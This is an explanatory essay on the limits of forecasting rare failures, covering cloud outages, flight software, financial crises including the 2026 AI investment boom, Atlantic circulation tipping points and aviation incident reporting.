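Google popularized the error budget, a way of deciding how fast to change a service. Managers choose a target such as 99.9% availability, which allows 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. While some of the budget remains, developers can release new features. Once outages have used it up, they stop releasing features and work on reliability. Nobody has to predict the next failure, because a bad month automatically slows the changes that cause many outages. The budget is a poor guide to rare disasters,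 though. The AWS event lasted about 14 and a half hours, as much failure as such a budget allows in 20 months, and there may have been no bad months beforehand to slow changes.

Fault injection means deliberately breaking parts of a working system. Netflix wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that switches off its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are around to respond. If servers rarely fail, the software that handles the loss of a server rarely runs, and it can stop working without anyone noticing. Causing small failures often makes that software run and shows engineers which safeguards no longer work. After its outage, AWS similarly added tests of the recovery process that had collapsed. These methods can only check failures that somebody has thought of causing, and they are more suitable for video services than for aircraft in flight.

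### Flight software and formal proof

Software on airliners has a very good record, even though nobody could have demonstrated its reliability beforehand. The certification standard requires developers to follow prescribed practices, such as tracing each requirement through to the code and testing it, but sets no failure probability for software. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini summed up this position as demanding a very low failure rate but accepting insufficient evidence because nobody could prove it. Some readers called that a caricature. Others later used the same paper to defend the standard, arguing that it was right not to require impossible proof.

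Good practices probably deserve much of the credit, but so do backup systems and pilots. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched its nose down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people, because its flight control software mishandled false readings from one sensor unit. The pilots recovered and landed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the flaw had caused such dives on only that flight in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft, so a test of a few thousand hours would almost certainly have missed it. By contrast, the software that pushed down the nose of the 737 MAX largely did what its designers had specified.

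Formal proof can cover inputs that nobody tests. An engineer writes a mathematical description of what a program must do and proves that the program always satisfies it. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random programs to test compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and found more than 325 faults. The few faults they found in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, were all outside the part the proof covered.

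Littlewood and Strigini's main reservation about proof still applies. A proof is about a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. A perfect proof that the 737 MAX software met its specification would not have prevented either crash. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and by 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were complaining that nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

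Proof offers another way to meet the FAA's target. At the required rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 90% chance of flying for 30 years without a failure. Engineers who had good reason to be 90% sure that a program contained no dangerous fault could claim the same chance without testing it for a billion hours. But the 90% is hard to justify, and if the program did contain a dangerous fault, it could cause a failure in the first week.

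### Forecasting failures in bulk

It is easier to predict how often software will fail than which fault will cause the next failure. Littlewood and Strigini found that models of how reliability grows often forecast accurately at modest levels of reliability, provided that the tests resemble real use. A developer can then say with some confidence that a system now fails about once in 1,000 hours.

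Outages at a large company also have a base rate. AWS lists seven major events from August 2019 to October 2025, or about one a year, and five of them were in Northern Virginia. If these events occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 63%. A company deciding whether to pay for backup servers in another region can use that figure, even though an AWS engineer could not predict which component will fail next.

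## Financial crises and forecasts that change what they forecast

A financial forecast can change what happens because the people it describes can read it, whereas a published forecast of AWS's next outage doesn't affect the servers. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $20 million in cash and $85 million in loans, so it can pay everyone eventually, but if it had to sell the loans this week, it would get only $60 million for them. If a respected analyst predicts that the bank will fail by Friday and the depositors believe her, they will all ask for their money. The bank can raise only $80 million, so it will fail. If she predicts that the bank is safe and they believe her, it will survive. Either forecast would come true, so a correct forecast would be little evidence of how well she understood the bank.

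A forecast is reflexive if it affects the outcome it describes. Reflexive forecasts can defeat themselves. If an analyst predicts a bank run and the government responds by guaranteeing the deposits, depositors have no reason to withdraw their money, and the prediction turns out wrong even though the analyst's reasoning was sound.

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas raised a similar problem with the models governments used to choose policies. Unemployment had often been low when inflation was high, so a government might think it could create jobs by letting prices rise. Lucas argued that workers and employers would come to expect the inflation and set wages to match, and the old relationship would no longer hold. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, implies that a model based on how people behaved under one policy may be a poor guide to how they will behave under another.

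The British economist Charles Goodhart had similarly noticed, while advising the Bank of England, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law. If regulators restrict bank lending whenever it grows too fast, some borrowers will go to lenders outside the banking statistics. Measured lending then slows while the risk keeps growing.

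### Twenty funds with the same limit

Banks and investment funds often summarise their risk as value at risk, a loss they expect to exceed only rarely. If a fund's one-day value at risk is $23 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

value at risk = 2.33 × daily volatility × value of holdings

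where volatility is the standard deviation of returns. Funds usually estimate it from recent prices, and many set a limit on their value at risk.

This treats price movements as something that happens to the fund, like the weather. Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin, then both at the London School of Economics, argued in the early 2000s that much financial risk is endogenous, meaning it comes from how market participants react to events and to each other. They compared markets with London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed alarmingly when it opened in June 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and because they all adjusted to the same movement, they made it worse.

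A hypothetical market shows how this works. Twenty funds each hold $1 billion of the same shares. Daily volatility is 1%, so each has a value at risk of $23.3 million, which is exactly its limit. Every evening the funds update their estimates of volatility using a common rule:

new volatility² = 0.94 × old volatility² + 0.06 × latest return²

Each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%. One day, bad news causes a 3% fall.

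| Day | Fall in price | Cause | New volatility | Most each fund may hold | Each fund must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | News | 1.22% | $822 million | $148 million |
| 2 | 3.0% | Sales by the funds | 1.38% | $722 million | $75 million |
| 3 | 1.5% | Sales by the funds | 1.39% | $718 million | Nothing |

The news lowered the price by 3%, and the funds' own selling lowered it by another 4.4%. If only one fund had followed this rule, it would have sold the same $148 million after the first day, moved the price by about 0.15%, and stopped. In each fund's model, a fall as large as the second day's had a probability of less than 1%, but anyone who knew all 20 limits could have calculated that fall the evening before.

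The damage depends on how much selling the market can absorb. If each $1 billion of sales lowered the price by only 0.5%, the funds would sell once and the price would fall by a further 1.5%. So a forecaster would need to know who holds the shares, what limits they have and who would buy from them. Hardly anyone outside the funds knows all of this.

### August 2007

In August 2007, several American funds that used computer models to trade shares lost heavily within a few days. David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, the chance of a fall that large on any given day is about 3 in 10^138. The universe is only about five trillion days old, so even one such day is overwhelming evidence that the model was wrong.

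Part of the explanation is that extreme days are much more common in real markets than the normal distribution implies. A better distribution would have made the losses look less improbable, but it wouldn't explain why similar funds lost money at the same time. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo at MIT later simulated a typical strategy of this kind and found large losses over three days, followed by a sharp recovery. They suggested that one or more large funds had sold in a hurry and pushed down the prices of shares that the others also held. The recovery supports this explanation, because bad news about the companies would probably have had a more lasting effect. But Khandani and Lo had no records of the funds' trades.

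Even with a better distribution, value at risk gives only the loss that a fund will exceed on one day in 100, not how much the fund will lose on that day. Two funds can report the same figure even if one would lose $25 million on that day and the other would lose $2 billion.

### Two views of predictability

Most of the officials who managed the 2008 crisis thought afterward that nobody could have predicted it. Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson called crises "unpredictable in terms of cause, timing, or the severity when they hit". His successor, Tim Geithner, wrote that nobody can reliably anticipate them, and the economist Gary Gorton called them "sudden, unpredictable events".

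The economists Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tested statistically whether dozens of conditions that people had blamed for the 2008 crisis explained why some countries suffered more than others, and found that few did. An early-warning system would have to predict when a crisis will happen as well as where. Rose and Spiegel doubted that such systems could work, because even with hindsight they had failed to explain where the crisis hit hardest, which is the easier half of the task.

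Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from data on 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They defined a crisis as either a banking panic or a fall of more than 30% in bank shares accompanied by many bank failures. They found 50 crises, a base rate of about 4% per country per year.

They then defined two danger zones. A country was in the business zone if business debt and share prices had both risen unusually fast over the previous three years. Debt growth had to be in the top fifth of the sample (a rise of about nine percentage points of GDP) and share price growth in the top third (about 30% after inflation). The household zone worked the same way with household debt and house prices.

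| Chance that a crisis begins within | Business zone | Household zone |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 13% | 14% |
| Two years | 27% | 26% |
| Three years | 45% | 37% |

When neither debt nor prices were growing fast, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 7%. At least one of the two signals preceded 64% of the crises.

Debt and prices together predict crises better than debt alone. In a simple regression by Greenwood and colleagues, debt growth alone explained only about 2.5% of the variation in whether a crisis followed within three years. They think the combination shows that lenders have become too optimistic. Easy credit pushes up prices, and higher prices make further loans look safe until borrowers or lenders are disappointed.

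These percentages are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. The 45% comes from 75 country-years (one country in one year), of which 34 came before a crisis. But a country often stayed in the zone for several years in a row, and many countries entered it together in the mid-2000s, so there were far fewer than 75 independent cases. The researchers also set their thresholds using the whole period, which a forecaster in 2005 could not have done. They got similar results when they used only the data available at each date and when they ended the study before 2008, but weaker results when they applied thresholds from before 2000 to later years. They also learned almost nothing from the household signal about developing countries, for which they had little data.

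### Vulnerable from 2002, in crisis in 2007

The United States was in the household danger zone every year from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. An economist who used the signal each year to predict a crisis "within three years" would have been wrong in 2002 and 2003 and right from 2004 to 2006, though the evidence that the country was vulnerable was much the same in all five years. Even in the zone, the chance that a crisis would begin in any given month of the first year was only about 1%.

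Paulson was therefore right about timing, because the signal narrows it only to a period of several years. But he was wrong if he meant that policymakers couldn't have known the risk was unusually high. Greenwood and colleagues, who also took into account how many other countries were in the zones, estimate that the chance of an American crisis within three years rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006.

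Their work also helps explain why Rose and Spiegel found so little. Germany was nowhere near either zone in 2007, but about a third of the other countries were in one, and a crisis reached Germany in 2008. The model that included other countries had put Germany's risk at 37%. A study that considers only a country's own economy will miss losses that come from abroad. The two studies also measured different things, since Rose and Spiegel tried to explain how badly each country suffered, while Greenwood and colleagues predicted only whether a banking crisis would begin.

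How the crisis would unfold was harder to foresee than its probability. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed) at the time, recalled that officials knew house prices were high and risky mortgages were in trouble. But they did not anticipate "the vulnerability of the financial system overall to a run" (quoted in Smith, 2022, *Why can't economists predict financial crises?*). Firms outside ordinary banking had been funding themselves with short-term loans that, unlike bank deposits, had no government insurance. Their lenders withdrew their money, as bank depositors had in the 1930s. An economist writing in the World Economic Forum's *Could the 2008 financial crisis have been predicted and avoided?* admits that he made a similar mistake, concentrating on imbalances in trade and lending between countries and missing the poor regulation of American finance.

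### False alarms and missed crises

A forecaster can catch more crises by lowering the threshold for an alarm, but more of the alarms will then be false. Greenwood and colleagues also tried a wider "yellow zone", which required only above-average debt growth and moderate price growth.

| Alarm | Country-years with an alarm | Share followed by a crisis within three years | Share of crises caught |
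|---|---|---|---|
| Both danger zones at once | 19 | 79% | 16% |
| Business zone | 75 | 45% | 40% |
| Household zone | 114 | 37% | 48% |
| Either danger zone | 170 | 36% | 64% |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 20% | 82% |

The widest alarm would have been on about 40% of the time and would still have missed nine crises. Seven of those came soon after an earlier crisis, before lending had time to boom again.

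Which alarm is best depends on what people do when it sounds. Greenwood and colleagues assume that a crisis costs about 150% of a year's GDP, spread over many years, because output often never returns to its earlier trend. They consider a measure, such as making banks hold more capital, that would make a crisis 30% less severe but cost 2% of a year's GDP if no crisis was coming. The measure would save 45% of GDP in a crisis. If p is the probability of a crisis, acting is worthwhile when

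p × 45% > (1 − p) × 2%

which is true whenever p is above about 4%. Alarms from either danger zone came true 36% of the time, so a government should act on them even though most would be false. Greenwood and colleagues calculate that never acting makes sense only if the measure would reduce the severity of a crisis by about 2% or less.

Their case for acting is strong if the measure works nearly as well as they assume, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorous estimates of its effect. They also took the fairly normal economic growth after false alarms as a hint that false alarms do little economic damage. That doesn't follow, because most of the damage comes from the government's response, and governments in those years were not responding to this alarm. The Lucas critique applies too, because the alarm will look less accurate if regulators act on it and prevent some crises.

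### People who foresaw 2008

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, probably came closest to foreseeing how the crisis would unfold. In a 2005 paper he argued that bankers' pay encouraged them to take hidden risks, and that if banks lost confidence in each other, lending between them could freeze and cause a full-blown crisis. This contradicts Bernanke's claim that no one had anticipated a run. But Rajan was assessing a vulnerability, and he did not say when lending would freeze.

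The economist Nouriel Roubini made a more specific forecast in September 2006. He predicted a housing collapse, mortgage defaults and a deep recession, and all three followed. In September 2022 he predicted a long and ugly American recession that would last through 2023, but the economy grew that year. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who had profited by betting against American mortgages before 2008, was warning of an imminent crash, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Michael Barr Says AI Has Potential To Raise Output*. A year later the Fed was still describing asset prices as high, so the crash was not imminent, though Burry may yet be right that one is coming.

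Smith has a similar complaint about economists outside the mainstream who say crises are easy to predict. He writes that their predictions of further crises since 2008 have not held up.

One success is weak evidence of skill when many people are making predictions. If 1,000 commentators each warn of a crisis in one year out of ten, chosen at random, about 100 of them will have warned in the year before any given crisis, and about ten will have warned before both that crisis and the next. Someone who warns every year will predict every crisis, but if crises occur in 4% of years, the warning will be wrong in 24 years out of 25. Judging a forecaster fairly requires all of their predictions, including the forgotten ones.

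Rajan and Roubini both gave reasons that turned out to be largely correct, which is better evidence that they weren't merely lucky than a correct date would have been. Burry's reasons in 2006 were also good, but that doesn't make his later warnings reliable, because they were about a different market.

### The AI investment boom

In November 2026 the Fed, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England published reports that treated the boom in AI investment as a risk to the financial system. Companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres. Debt issued for advanced computing had reached $680 billion by October, five times the total for 2023, and made up nearly a third of new investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, according to *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026).

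Fed Governor Michael Barr expected the seven largest AI firms to owe more than $800 billion by the end of the year, and said their other obligations, such as leases, energy contracts and guarantees, could exceed $3 trillion (quoted in Richter, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*, 2026). He also described more than $100 billion of "circular financing", in which cloud companies and chipmakers invest in smaller AI firms that use the money to buy chips or computing time from those investors. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) points out that these arrangements make real demand hard to measure, while share prices depend on very ambitious profit expectations.

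The central banks also worried about forced selling like that in the example of the 20 funds. Barr warned that hedge funds with large debts might have to sell quickly if AI shares fell, which could lead to "self-reinforcing fire sales", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that he also said traders who rely on similar AI models might act as a herd. A mild case of forced selling may already have happened in another market. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites market intelligence that hedge funds cutting their debts had helped push up French government borrowing costs, although the effects had spread little to other markets.

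The November reports are vulnerability assessments. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) shows the method. Fed staff review four kinds of weakness (high asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, borrowing by financial firms, and unstable funding) and then list events that could interact with them. The November reports give no date for a crisis. Central bankers have good reason to avoid dates, because if Barr had predicted a March crash, many investors would have sold in November.

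Newspapers gave prominence to a survey in which 87% of respondents named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring and 30% the previous autumn (the last figure is from WICPA's *Fed survey*, 2025). The survey asked which shocks would do the most damage over the next 12 to 18 months "if realized" (Federal Reserve, *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*), so respondents could name an AI crash even if they thought it very unlikely. The rising percentages therefore don't measure the probability of a crisis. The survey also had only 23 respondents (Mint, 2026), so 87% means 20 people.

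A crash in AI shares need not cause a banking crisis. The Fed compared the AI boom with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which ended with huge losses for shareholders but no American banking crisis. Barr said he was less concerned about direct losses because debt still paid for a limited part of the investment, and that large banks had plenty of capital. But Mint reports that the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centre developers and related companies.

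Greenwood and colleagues' business zone offers a rough check on how dangerous the debt is. The zone requires business debt to rise by about nine percentage points of GDP in three years, or about $2.7 trillion in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. Even if the seven firms had borrowed their whole $800 billion in that time, they would account for only about 30% of that rise. Their other obligations, of more than $3 trillion, could cover the whole rise if counted as debt, but this would overstate the danger, because the figure is a maximum and not all of the obligations arose in the last three years. By Goodhart's reasoning, leaving them out could understate the danger, because companies can take on similar risks in forms that the debt statistics don't count.

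A dated forecast could give the probability that an American banking crisis, as Greenwood and colleagues define it, will begin before the end of 2029. Based on their data, a forecaster might start at about 7% if the country is in normal times and about 45% if it is in the business zone. The choice between those figures depends largely on whether the leases, contracts and guarantees would behave like debt in a downturn.

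## Climate tipping points and the limits of early-warning signals

Ocean currents don't react to forecasts as bank depositors do, but some of the changes climate scientists would most like to predict have never happened while anyone was measuring them.

Most forecasts of the atmosphere are easier than forecasts of tipping points. Weather forecasters can check their work the next day. Scientists who project average warming must wait decades to check theirs, but averaging over the whole planet and many years removes most of the variation caused by weather. Their projections are also conditional on a given rise in greenhouse gases. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and his colleagues compared projections published since the 1970s with the warming that followed. Most were close, especially after the team allowed for wrong guesses about future emissions.

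Abrupt transitions are much harder to forecast. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate shifts into a different state and stays there, even if conditions return to what they were just before the shift. Scientists suspect that the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) have such thresholds. The AMOC is a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. A model can predict gradual warming correctly and still get these thresholds wrong.

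### Slow recovery as a warning

Many systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern scientists call critical slowing down. A ball at the bottom of a bowl behaves similarly. It rolls back quickly after a push, but it takes longer if the bowl becomes shallower, and once the bowl is flat, the next push sends it away for good.

Suppose x is the difference between a current's strength and its normal value. In the simplest model,

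dx = −λx dt + σ dW

where λ is the recovery rate, dW stands for random disturbances such as storms, and σ is their typical size. While λ and σ stay roughly constant,

variance of x = σ² / 2λ

autocorrelation of x = e^(−λΔt)

Autocorrelation measures how closely each value resembles the one a time Δt earlier. Both quantities rise as λ falls.

| | Far from the tipping point | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
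| Recovery rate λ | 1 per year | 0.25 per year |
| Time to lose half of a disturbance | 8 months | 2.8 years |
| Variance | 0.5σ² | 2σ² |
| One-year autocorrelation | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The variance quadruples because the current is still recovering from one storm when the next arrives. The method is attractive because it needs only a long record of one quantity and no realistic model of the ocean.

Predicting when λ will reach zero from its trend requires knowing which kind of tipping point the system is approaching. In a fold, the stable state merges with an unstable one and both disappear. In a Hopf bifurcation, the system starts to oscillate out of control. In *From trends to optimized forecasts*, Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) explain that if the pressure on the system rises steadily, λ² falls in a straight line before a fold, whereas λ itself falls in a straight line before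 a Hopf bifurcation. If λ took a century to fall from 1 to 0.25, it would reach zero about 7 years later in a fold and about 33 years later in a Hopf bifurcation. Du Plessis and colleagues think both kinds could be relevant to the climate.

Detecting the slowdown also takes time. When λ has fallen from 1 to 0.75, the system is already 44% of the way to a fold, but the autocorrelation has risen only from 0.37 to 0.47. With 50 yearly measurements, an estimate of either autocorrelation has a standard error of 0.12 or 0.13, which is too large to distinguish the rise from chance. A fall in λ to 0.25 would be fairly easy to detect, but by then the system is 94% of the way to the fold.

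### Tipping without a warning

Slower recovery gives warning of bifurcation-induced tipping, in which conditions change slowly until the bowl no longer holds the ball. In noise-induced tipping, random pushes throw the ball over the rim even though the bowl has kept its shape. Recovery need not slow first, although a ball in a shallow bowl is easier to throw out. In rate-induced tipping, the bowl moves so fast that the ball can't keep up and rolls over the side, though it would have stayed in if the bowl had moved along the same path slowly. The standard signals are unreliable here too, because they depend on the ball staying near the bottom.

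The Atlantic circulation may be vulnerable to all three. Its surface water sinks in the far north because it is cold and salty. Fresh water from rain or melting ice makes it lighter, which weakens the circulation, and a weaker circulation brings less salt north. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates this feedback with a simple model that divides the ocean into five boxes. Without random disturbances, the circulation collapsed when the inflow of fresh water, rising over 10,000 years, passed 530,000 cubic metres a second. When the inflow rose within 200 years, 410,000 was enough. The researchers then added random disturbances and ran the model 20,000 times with the inflow rising to 390,000 over 200 years. The circulation collapsed in 21% of these runs, although the inflow was the same in all of them.

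Another test checked whether variance, autocorrelation or the strength of the ocean circulation could distinguish 50,000 simulated runs that collapsed from 50,000 that did not. Two hundred years before the collapse, none of the three did better than guessing. A neural network trained on such runs did better, and by about 100 years before the collapse it gave clearly higher probabilities, on average, to the runs that later collapsed. But it learned from tens of thousands of simulated collapses, and nobody has recorded one in the real ocean. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that such networks are still prone to false alarms in cases unlike their training data.

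Nearly identical conditions can lead to different outcomes in more detailed models too. In *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025) ran a climate model of medium complexity ten times for each of three emissions scenarios. The circulation survived with low emissions and collapsed in every run with high emissions. With intermediate emissions, it collapsed in some runs but not others, depending on small differences in the starting conditions. They caution against treating these results as projections, because the model is simplified. But if the real ocean behaves this way, a scientist who knew all future emissions might still be able to give only a probability of collapse.

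### A date for the Atlantic

*New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2023) describes a simulated collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). Several European cities cooled by 5 to 15°C in the simulation, and February temperatures in Bergen, Norway, fell by about 3.5°C per decade. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) considers a full collapse this century unlikely.

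Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) came to a much more alarming conclusion in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of the century if emissions continued, with a 95% confidence interval from 2025 to 2095. Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so they used a substitute that should vary with it. They took sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic since 1870 and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. The variance and autocorrelation of this record had both risen beyond their normal range. They then assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold under steadily rising pressure, and calculated which collapse date best fitted the record.

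Unlike many climate warnings, this forecast gives dates, but its interval accounts only for random variation and holds only if the model is correct. In a preprint of the paper, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave an interval of 2034 to 2128, so revisions to their own analysis made the later limit 33 years earlier. Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* said the circulation could shut down "as early as 2025, and no later than 2095", omitting the assumptions and the 5% chance of a date outside the interval.

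Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, applied the same method to other data. Using a different set of temperature records moved the estimated collapse date from this century to the 3000s, and using a different fingerprint as well moved it beyond 4700. When they allowed for measurement errors, the dates ranged from 2050 to infinity, meaning that the circulation might never tip.

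Much of this disagreement comes from gaps in old temperature records. Few ships measured the North Atlantic in the 19th century, so the people who compile the records have to fill in missing values. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used records compiled with a procedure that smooths out fluctuations where data are scarce. The variance in those records rose partly because measurements became more common. In the other records, it did not rise over the whole period. This is a serious problem for the forecast because Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had considered variance the more reliable of the two signals.

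Ben-Yami and colleagues also tested the method on 10,000 artificial records from a system that could not tip. It produced a date every time, so getting a date from it is not evidence that a tipping point exists. They also doubt that the pressure on the circulation will keep rising steadily, because the warming effect of carbon dioxide would keep growing at its past pace only in an extreme scenario in which fossil fuel use grows rapidly.

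A simulated collapse is a fairer test of the method because its date is known. In the simulation by van Westen and colleagues, the method dated the collapse accurately from one particular 130-year period, but inaccurately from most 150-year periods. The real record is about 150 years long, and nobody can tell whether it covers a period that would give an accurate date. The objections leave little reason to prefer the published interval to a much wider one, though they don't show that the circulation is safe until 2095.

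### Evidence that the circulation is less stable

Ben-Yami and colleagues reject the predicted collapse date but still think that the circulation is losing stability, because the slowdown in its recovery is still statistically significant after they allow for errors in the data. Detecting slower recovery requires fewer assumptions than dating a collapse, because an analyst does not need to know how the trend will continue.

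*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* by Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) reports rising autocorrelation in four sets of temperature records from the eastern part of the far North Atlantic. The same signal appeared in a leading climate model, but only in the 2040s, about 50 years later than in the observations. Three of the four people who wrote the paper discussed above also contributed to this study.

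Shin and colleagues think the model's circulation is too stable because it carries too much fresh water into the Atlantic. When the circulation weakens, less fresh water arrives, so salt builds up and strengthens the circulation again. Observation-based estimates put this inflow at about 100,000 cubic metres a second in the 1990s, but in the model it was 220,000. The modelled inflow fell to the level estimated for around 2000 only by about 2050, and the warning signal appeared at about the same time. Shin and colleagues conclude that the real circulation could reach a tipping point much earlier than leading models suggest, but they advise against using such signals to infer a date.

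The statistical and physical signals agree, which makes the researchers' case stronger than either signal would alone. But the case depends on a single climate model, and they looked for an explanation of the 50-year gap after finding it. Other simulations give conflicting results on whether the statistical signals appear at all. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* that the signals gave up to 250 years of warning in one detailed climate model, after about 550 years of monitoring. Van Westen and colleagues found no consistent rise in variance or autocorrelation before the collapse in their model.

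"Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course" proposes monitoring how much fresh water the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. In the paper's simulation, this quantity reached a minimum shortly before the circulation collapsed, and the timing of the minimum could be estimated almost 100 years ahead. In the real ocean, the quantity has been falling for about 40 years, which is why the paper describes the circulation as on course to tip. However, the paper acknowledges that the records are too short to show how far away the minimum is. It also relies on only one simulated collapse, which required adding fresh water at about 80 times the rate at which Greenland's ice sheet is now melting. The paper attributes the need for so much fresh water to known errors in the model's rainfall.

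### What longer records would not settle

Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, argues that prediction would be difficult even with good data, partly because a system losing stability may have several states to move into. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have produced four stable states, including one in which only the north melts and one in which only the south does. The Atlantic circulation could similarly stop in one region and continue in another. A slow recovery shows that the present state is weakening, but not which state comes next.

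Andrew Watson of the University of Exeter made a similar point about the 2023 forecast in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper warning of a collapse*. He thought the signs of instability might mean only that water would start to sink in different places. An abrupt weakening of the currents south of Greenland would be a lesser change than a collapse, but *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic*, a study of the region's past based on shells, warns that it would still have substantial effects around the North Atlantic.

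Lohmann also points out that greenhouse gases are rising quickly compared with the time the deep ocean takes to adjust, so the circulation is probably far from the balance that the standard signals require. In his simulation of a simple system under fast-changing conditions, variance and autocorrelation did not rise sharply until long after the system had crossed its threshold. Even that late signal was clear only in an average over 10,000 runs. It was much weaker in individual records, which are all that exist for the real ocean.

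Scientists also can't test their methods on an earlier case, because no climate system has tipped from human emissions while people were taking detailed measurements. Seismologists, by contrast, can check a prediction method against thousands of past earthquakes. Prehistory offers some substitutes. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* describes two times when the climate of a wetter Africa began to flicker between wet and dry more than a thousand years before it dried out. These examples are encouraging, but natural causes drove the changes, and the evidence comes from lake sediments. Researchers who study only transitions that happened also can't count how often a climate flickered and then recovered.

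Together these difficulties create what Lohmann calls a catch-22. Scientists need a realistic model of the system to tell whether a signal comes from slowing recovery and whether a large or small change will follow, yet the signals were attractive because they seemed to work without one. Lohmann still accepts the signals as one line of evidence among several, provided that theory, models and observations agree.

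### Acting without a date

Scientists know of a feedback that could make the Atlantic circulation collapse, have simulated collapses in several models, and have some evidence that the circulation has become less stable. They could also estimate the probability of collapse for each level of emissions, although current models differ too much for anyone to trust a precise figure. Du Plessis and colleagues recommend forecasts that cover a fixed period, such as the next 20 to 50 years, so that people can check them.

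Cutting emissions can be justified without knowing when a climate threshold will be crossed. Suppose scientists know only that a threshold lies between 1.5°C and 4°C of warming, with every value equally likely. Each tenth of a degree within that range would then add four percentage points to the chance of crossing it, so limiting warming to 2.5°C instead of 3°C would reduce the chance from 60% to 40%. The real range and its probabilities are open to dispute, but the reasoning holds as long as further warming makes a crossing more likely. Slower warming would also reduce the danger of rate-induced tipping.

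Better warnings are useful only if they could change what people do. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if the circulation collapsed within 50 years. It is worth taking if the probability of collapse is above 2%. Experts whose estimates range from 5% to 40% should all support it, so a better forecast would make no difference. If the precaution cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 20%, which is within the range of their estimates, so a better forecast could be very valuable. As in finance, a false alarm may do much less harm than a missed disaster, but Du Plessis and colleagues point out that false alarms also make people trust the next warning less.

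Preparing for a collapse depends much more on timing than preventing one does, and no existing method can reliably predict the date. A farmer in Norway who switches to hardier crops 200 years too early loses money every year, but one who waits for the cooling to begin may have only a few harvests to adapt.

Uncertainty about the threshold also makes it harder for governments to work together. Du Plessis and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate less when they don't know where a threshold lies, since each can hope there is still room for their own emissions. Governments have sometimes overcome this, as when they agreed in 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

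## Learning from accidents and near misses in aviation

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that became safe by studying its failures. Airlines make nearly 39 million flights a year and have had thousands of accidents to learn from, whereas nobody has ever measured a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. When someone reports an event, an investigator independent of the regulator and the courts works out the causes and sends recommendations to everyone who could prevent a repeat. The regulator can make these recommendations compulsory.

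### From a report to a rule

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

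The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, controllers and others send in reports, NASA staff remove the names, and anyone can search the database. In return, the FAA waives the penalty for breaking a rule if the person broke it unintentionally, sent a report within ten days, and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

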